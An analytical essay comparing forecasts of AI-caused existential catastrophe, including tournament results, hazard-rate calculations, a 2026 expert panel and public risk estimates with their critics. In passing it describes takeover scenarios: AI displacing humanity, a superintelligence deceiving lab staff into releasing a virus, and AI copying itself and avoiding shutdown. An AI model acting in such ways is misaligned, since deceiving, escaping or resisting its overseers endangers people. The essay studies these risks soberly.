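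The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two groups' estimates still did not overlap at the end, when the most worried sceptic gave 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group gave 2.4%.

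The concerned group and the sceptics both gave a median probability of around 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. They disagreed about whether such AI would have goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard it would be to do so, and how well society would respond. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%.

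The gap is only partly due to some sceptics' belief that people in remote places would be hard to kill. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, including the argument based on what people did to other large mammals.

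### What a century implies about a thousand years

If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − h)^T.

If the yearly hazard h changes over time, the chance of survival is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃) and so on. Humanity then has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum. A hazard that falls too slowly doesn't meet this condition. In each row of the table, the hazard starts at about 0.3% a year.

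| How the hazard changes | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| It falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| It halves every 50 years | 85% | 80% | 80% |

In the second row the hazard keeps falling, but the yearly hazards still add up without limit, so survival eventually becomes as unlikely as in the first row. In the third row the yearly hazards add up to about 22%, and nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries.

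The concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe over 77 years is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.29% a year, which would make a catastrophe about 94% likely within a thousand years. The sceptics' 0.12% is equivalent to 0.0016% a year, or about 1.5% over a thousand years. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group therefore seems to expect the danger sooner than the sceptics do.

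That comparison mixes two kinds of outcome. The thousand-year question covered extinction as well as AI halving the population or lowering people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. Participants also gave separate forecasts of this broader set of harms for three periods, and the yearly hazards below come from those forecasts.

| Period | Concerned group | Yearly hazard | Sceptics | Yearly hazard |
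|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |

These rates are rough, because medians of separate answers need not add up. The sceptics' medians for the three periods come to 39.6%, but their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. Half of the risk they foresee comes after 2200, mainly because that period lasts 823 years. Their yearly hazard peaks in the 22nd century and then falls to about a quarter of its peak. If their rate before 2100 continued for a thousand years, the total would be 64%, more than twice their 30% estimate. So both groups expect AI to become less dangerous eventually, and they differ mostly about when the worst period comes and how bad it will be.

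### Surviving after AI takes over

A low hazard in later centuries could mean that people had learned to control AI, or that AI was securely in charge and had decided to leave them alone. Rosenberg and colleagues asked a concerned group and a sceptical group when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the 11 sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

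Someone who holds both of the concerned group's median views thinks AI is 50% likely to displace people by 2045, but only 20% likely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That person must give at least a 30% chance to AI displacing people by 2045 without causing such a catastrophe this century. So even people selected for their worry about AI may see survival with greatly reduced influence as one of the likelier outcomes.

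Displacement by AI would not necessarily be bad. Some participants said they didn't consider it harmful in itself, and the question could arguably cover AI systems that faithfully carry out people's wishes. But a future in which people lived comfortably with no way to change what AI did would not count as a loss in either the existential-catastrophe forecast or the broader thousand-year forecast.

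The sceptics expected displacement so late partly because some important tasks might still need people after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, and because robots might take much longer to improve than software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because of cost, coordinated decisions or something else. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

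### What experts forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a wave of questions from May and June, including whether AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The experts' median forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improved.

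| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Of the two scenarios, the rapid one is closer to superintelligence. The experts' answers for it imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century. Like both groups in the earlier study, these experts seem to expect the danger to ease but not to disappear quickly. If the risk stayed at 0.1% a year after 2100, at least one such catastrophe would be more likely than not within a thousand years. Humanity could survive several of them, since each might leave up to 90% of people alive.

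The panel also forecast whether democracies will become authoritarian, which is one way people could lose influence. Eight of the ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight will become authoritarian by 2040.

Survey estimates of existential risk depend heavily on who answers. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 with 170 responses. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance that the long-run effect of AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would be an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, while the 29 who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave 8%. Interest in the subject probably affects who attends such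 conferences and who answers such surveys, so neither figure reliably represents expert opinion.

### "More than 10%" and its critics

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right to worry. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger called the risk from existing models low but said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

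The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, about the figure. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and said it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%. He also said nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly five times the rate implied by the expert panel's answers under rapid progress, even though the panel was forecasting a much smaller disaster. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have about a 35% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But Hubinger gave no forecast beyond the decade, and his figure is also consistent with a short, very dangerous period followed by a safer one.

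Other specialists reject the number. In Vennavally-Rao's *‘Really scary’* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says it felt like "a number thrown out for effect", though he thinks Coxon's concerns are reasonable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called Hinton's estimates unscientific. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, Hinton answered in October that he was not making a prediction. He gives a number, now 10% to 20% over the coming decades, to convey that the danger is serious, as one might warn somebody not to get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. A calculation shouldn't rely heavily on a figure chosen for that purpose.

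The more substantial criticism is that nobody has specified how AI would kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, points out that somebody with a design for a virus still has to make it under exactly the right conditions and spread it, and that laws and controls on supplies already stop most people from using openly available blueprints for chemical weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Coxon himself has conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey.

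Defenders of the high estimates describe some ways extinction could happen. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests a superintelligence could trick laboratory staff into making and releasing a virus. But Nate Soares thinks such details hardly matter, because a system that had greatly improved itself would find methods nobody has imagined.

Xing's objection is strong for the next few years, when AI would still need people to do most physical work, but weaker over a century, because AI might come to run laboratories and factories itself. Soares is right that a person can expect to lose to a much better opponent without knowing how. But people who expect to lose to a chess program base that expectation on thousands of earlier games, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. The missing details are therefore a good reason to doubt any precise percentage, including a very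 low one.

Khlaaf's demand for tests is hard to meet. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would bring the sceptics and the concerned participants closer together. The best candidate was a finding by METR or a similar organisation that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. With such a finding, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Without it, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to about 23%. Learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

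### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of the field, 41% of those polled thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up that September found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that had since occurred.

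Later forecasts have not obviously done better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of these seven famous mathematics problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Levent Alpoge proved in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter. Spread evenly over 15 years, the forecast implied only about a 6% chance of such a result in any one year. One early success doesn't refute the forecast, but it fits the pattern of AI advancing faster than forecasters expected.

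Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how much harm it will cause. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought powerful AI was 90% likely by 2100, so its earlier arrival would not by itself show that they were wrong about extinction. It would, however, bring forward some of the danger they expected later. The 2026 panel's answers also suggest that speed matters, since the experts' figure for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

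A similar problem affects forecasts of biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in a memo that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. It also found that experts underestimated what AI could already do, so the 1.5% estimate may have applied sooner than they expected.

Forecasts over a century or a thousand years have no useful track record. Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from political questions that resolved within two years. Experts have beaten simple extrapolation on some questions over 25 years, but they were much less accurate than over short periods. Forecasters also can't receive credit for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to give it.

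### Do these estimates assume that nobody steers?

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume only that human-level AI would exist, and the 2026 panel was asked to assume only a speed of progress. Neither survey specified whether governments or companies would act together. The panel evidently expected some action, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

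In the adversarial collaboration, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave expected policy responses as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in research had begun to look more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after concluding that Europe and the United States would probably adopt useful regulation. These three would have given higher estimates if they had assumed no steering.

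The study's closest test of this was to have participants imagine particular events. If researchers found a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accepted, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%. They thought this only 5% likely, so their forecast without a solution would be only slightly higher, at about 26%. The solution would not change the sceptics' forecast, and an enforced international pause of at least six months would lower it only from 0.10% to 0.09%. These answers don't show what either group would have forecast if they had ruled out every collective effort at once.

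Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome by default if AI escapes control and nobody has made it care about people. This scenario is closer to an unsteered transition but still narrower, since commercial training might give AI some concern for people even without steering.

The more likely a forecaster thinks steering is to succeed, the more their overall risk estimate understates the risk without steering. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 10% and thinks successful steering would cut the risk to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Their estimate for an unsteered transition should then be about 11% if they give steering a 10% chance of succeeding, and about 36% if they give it a 90% chance.
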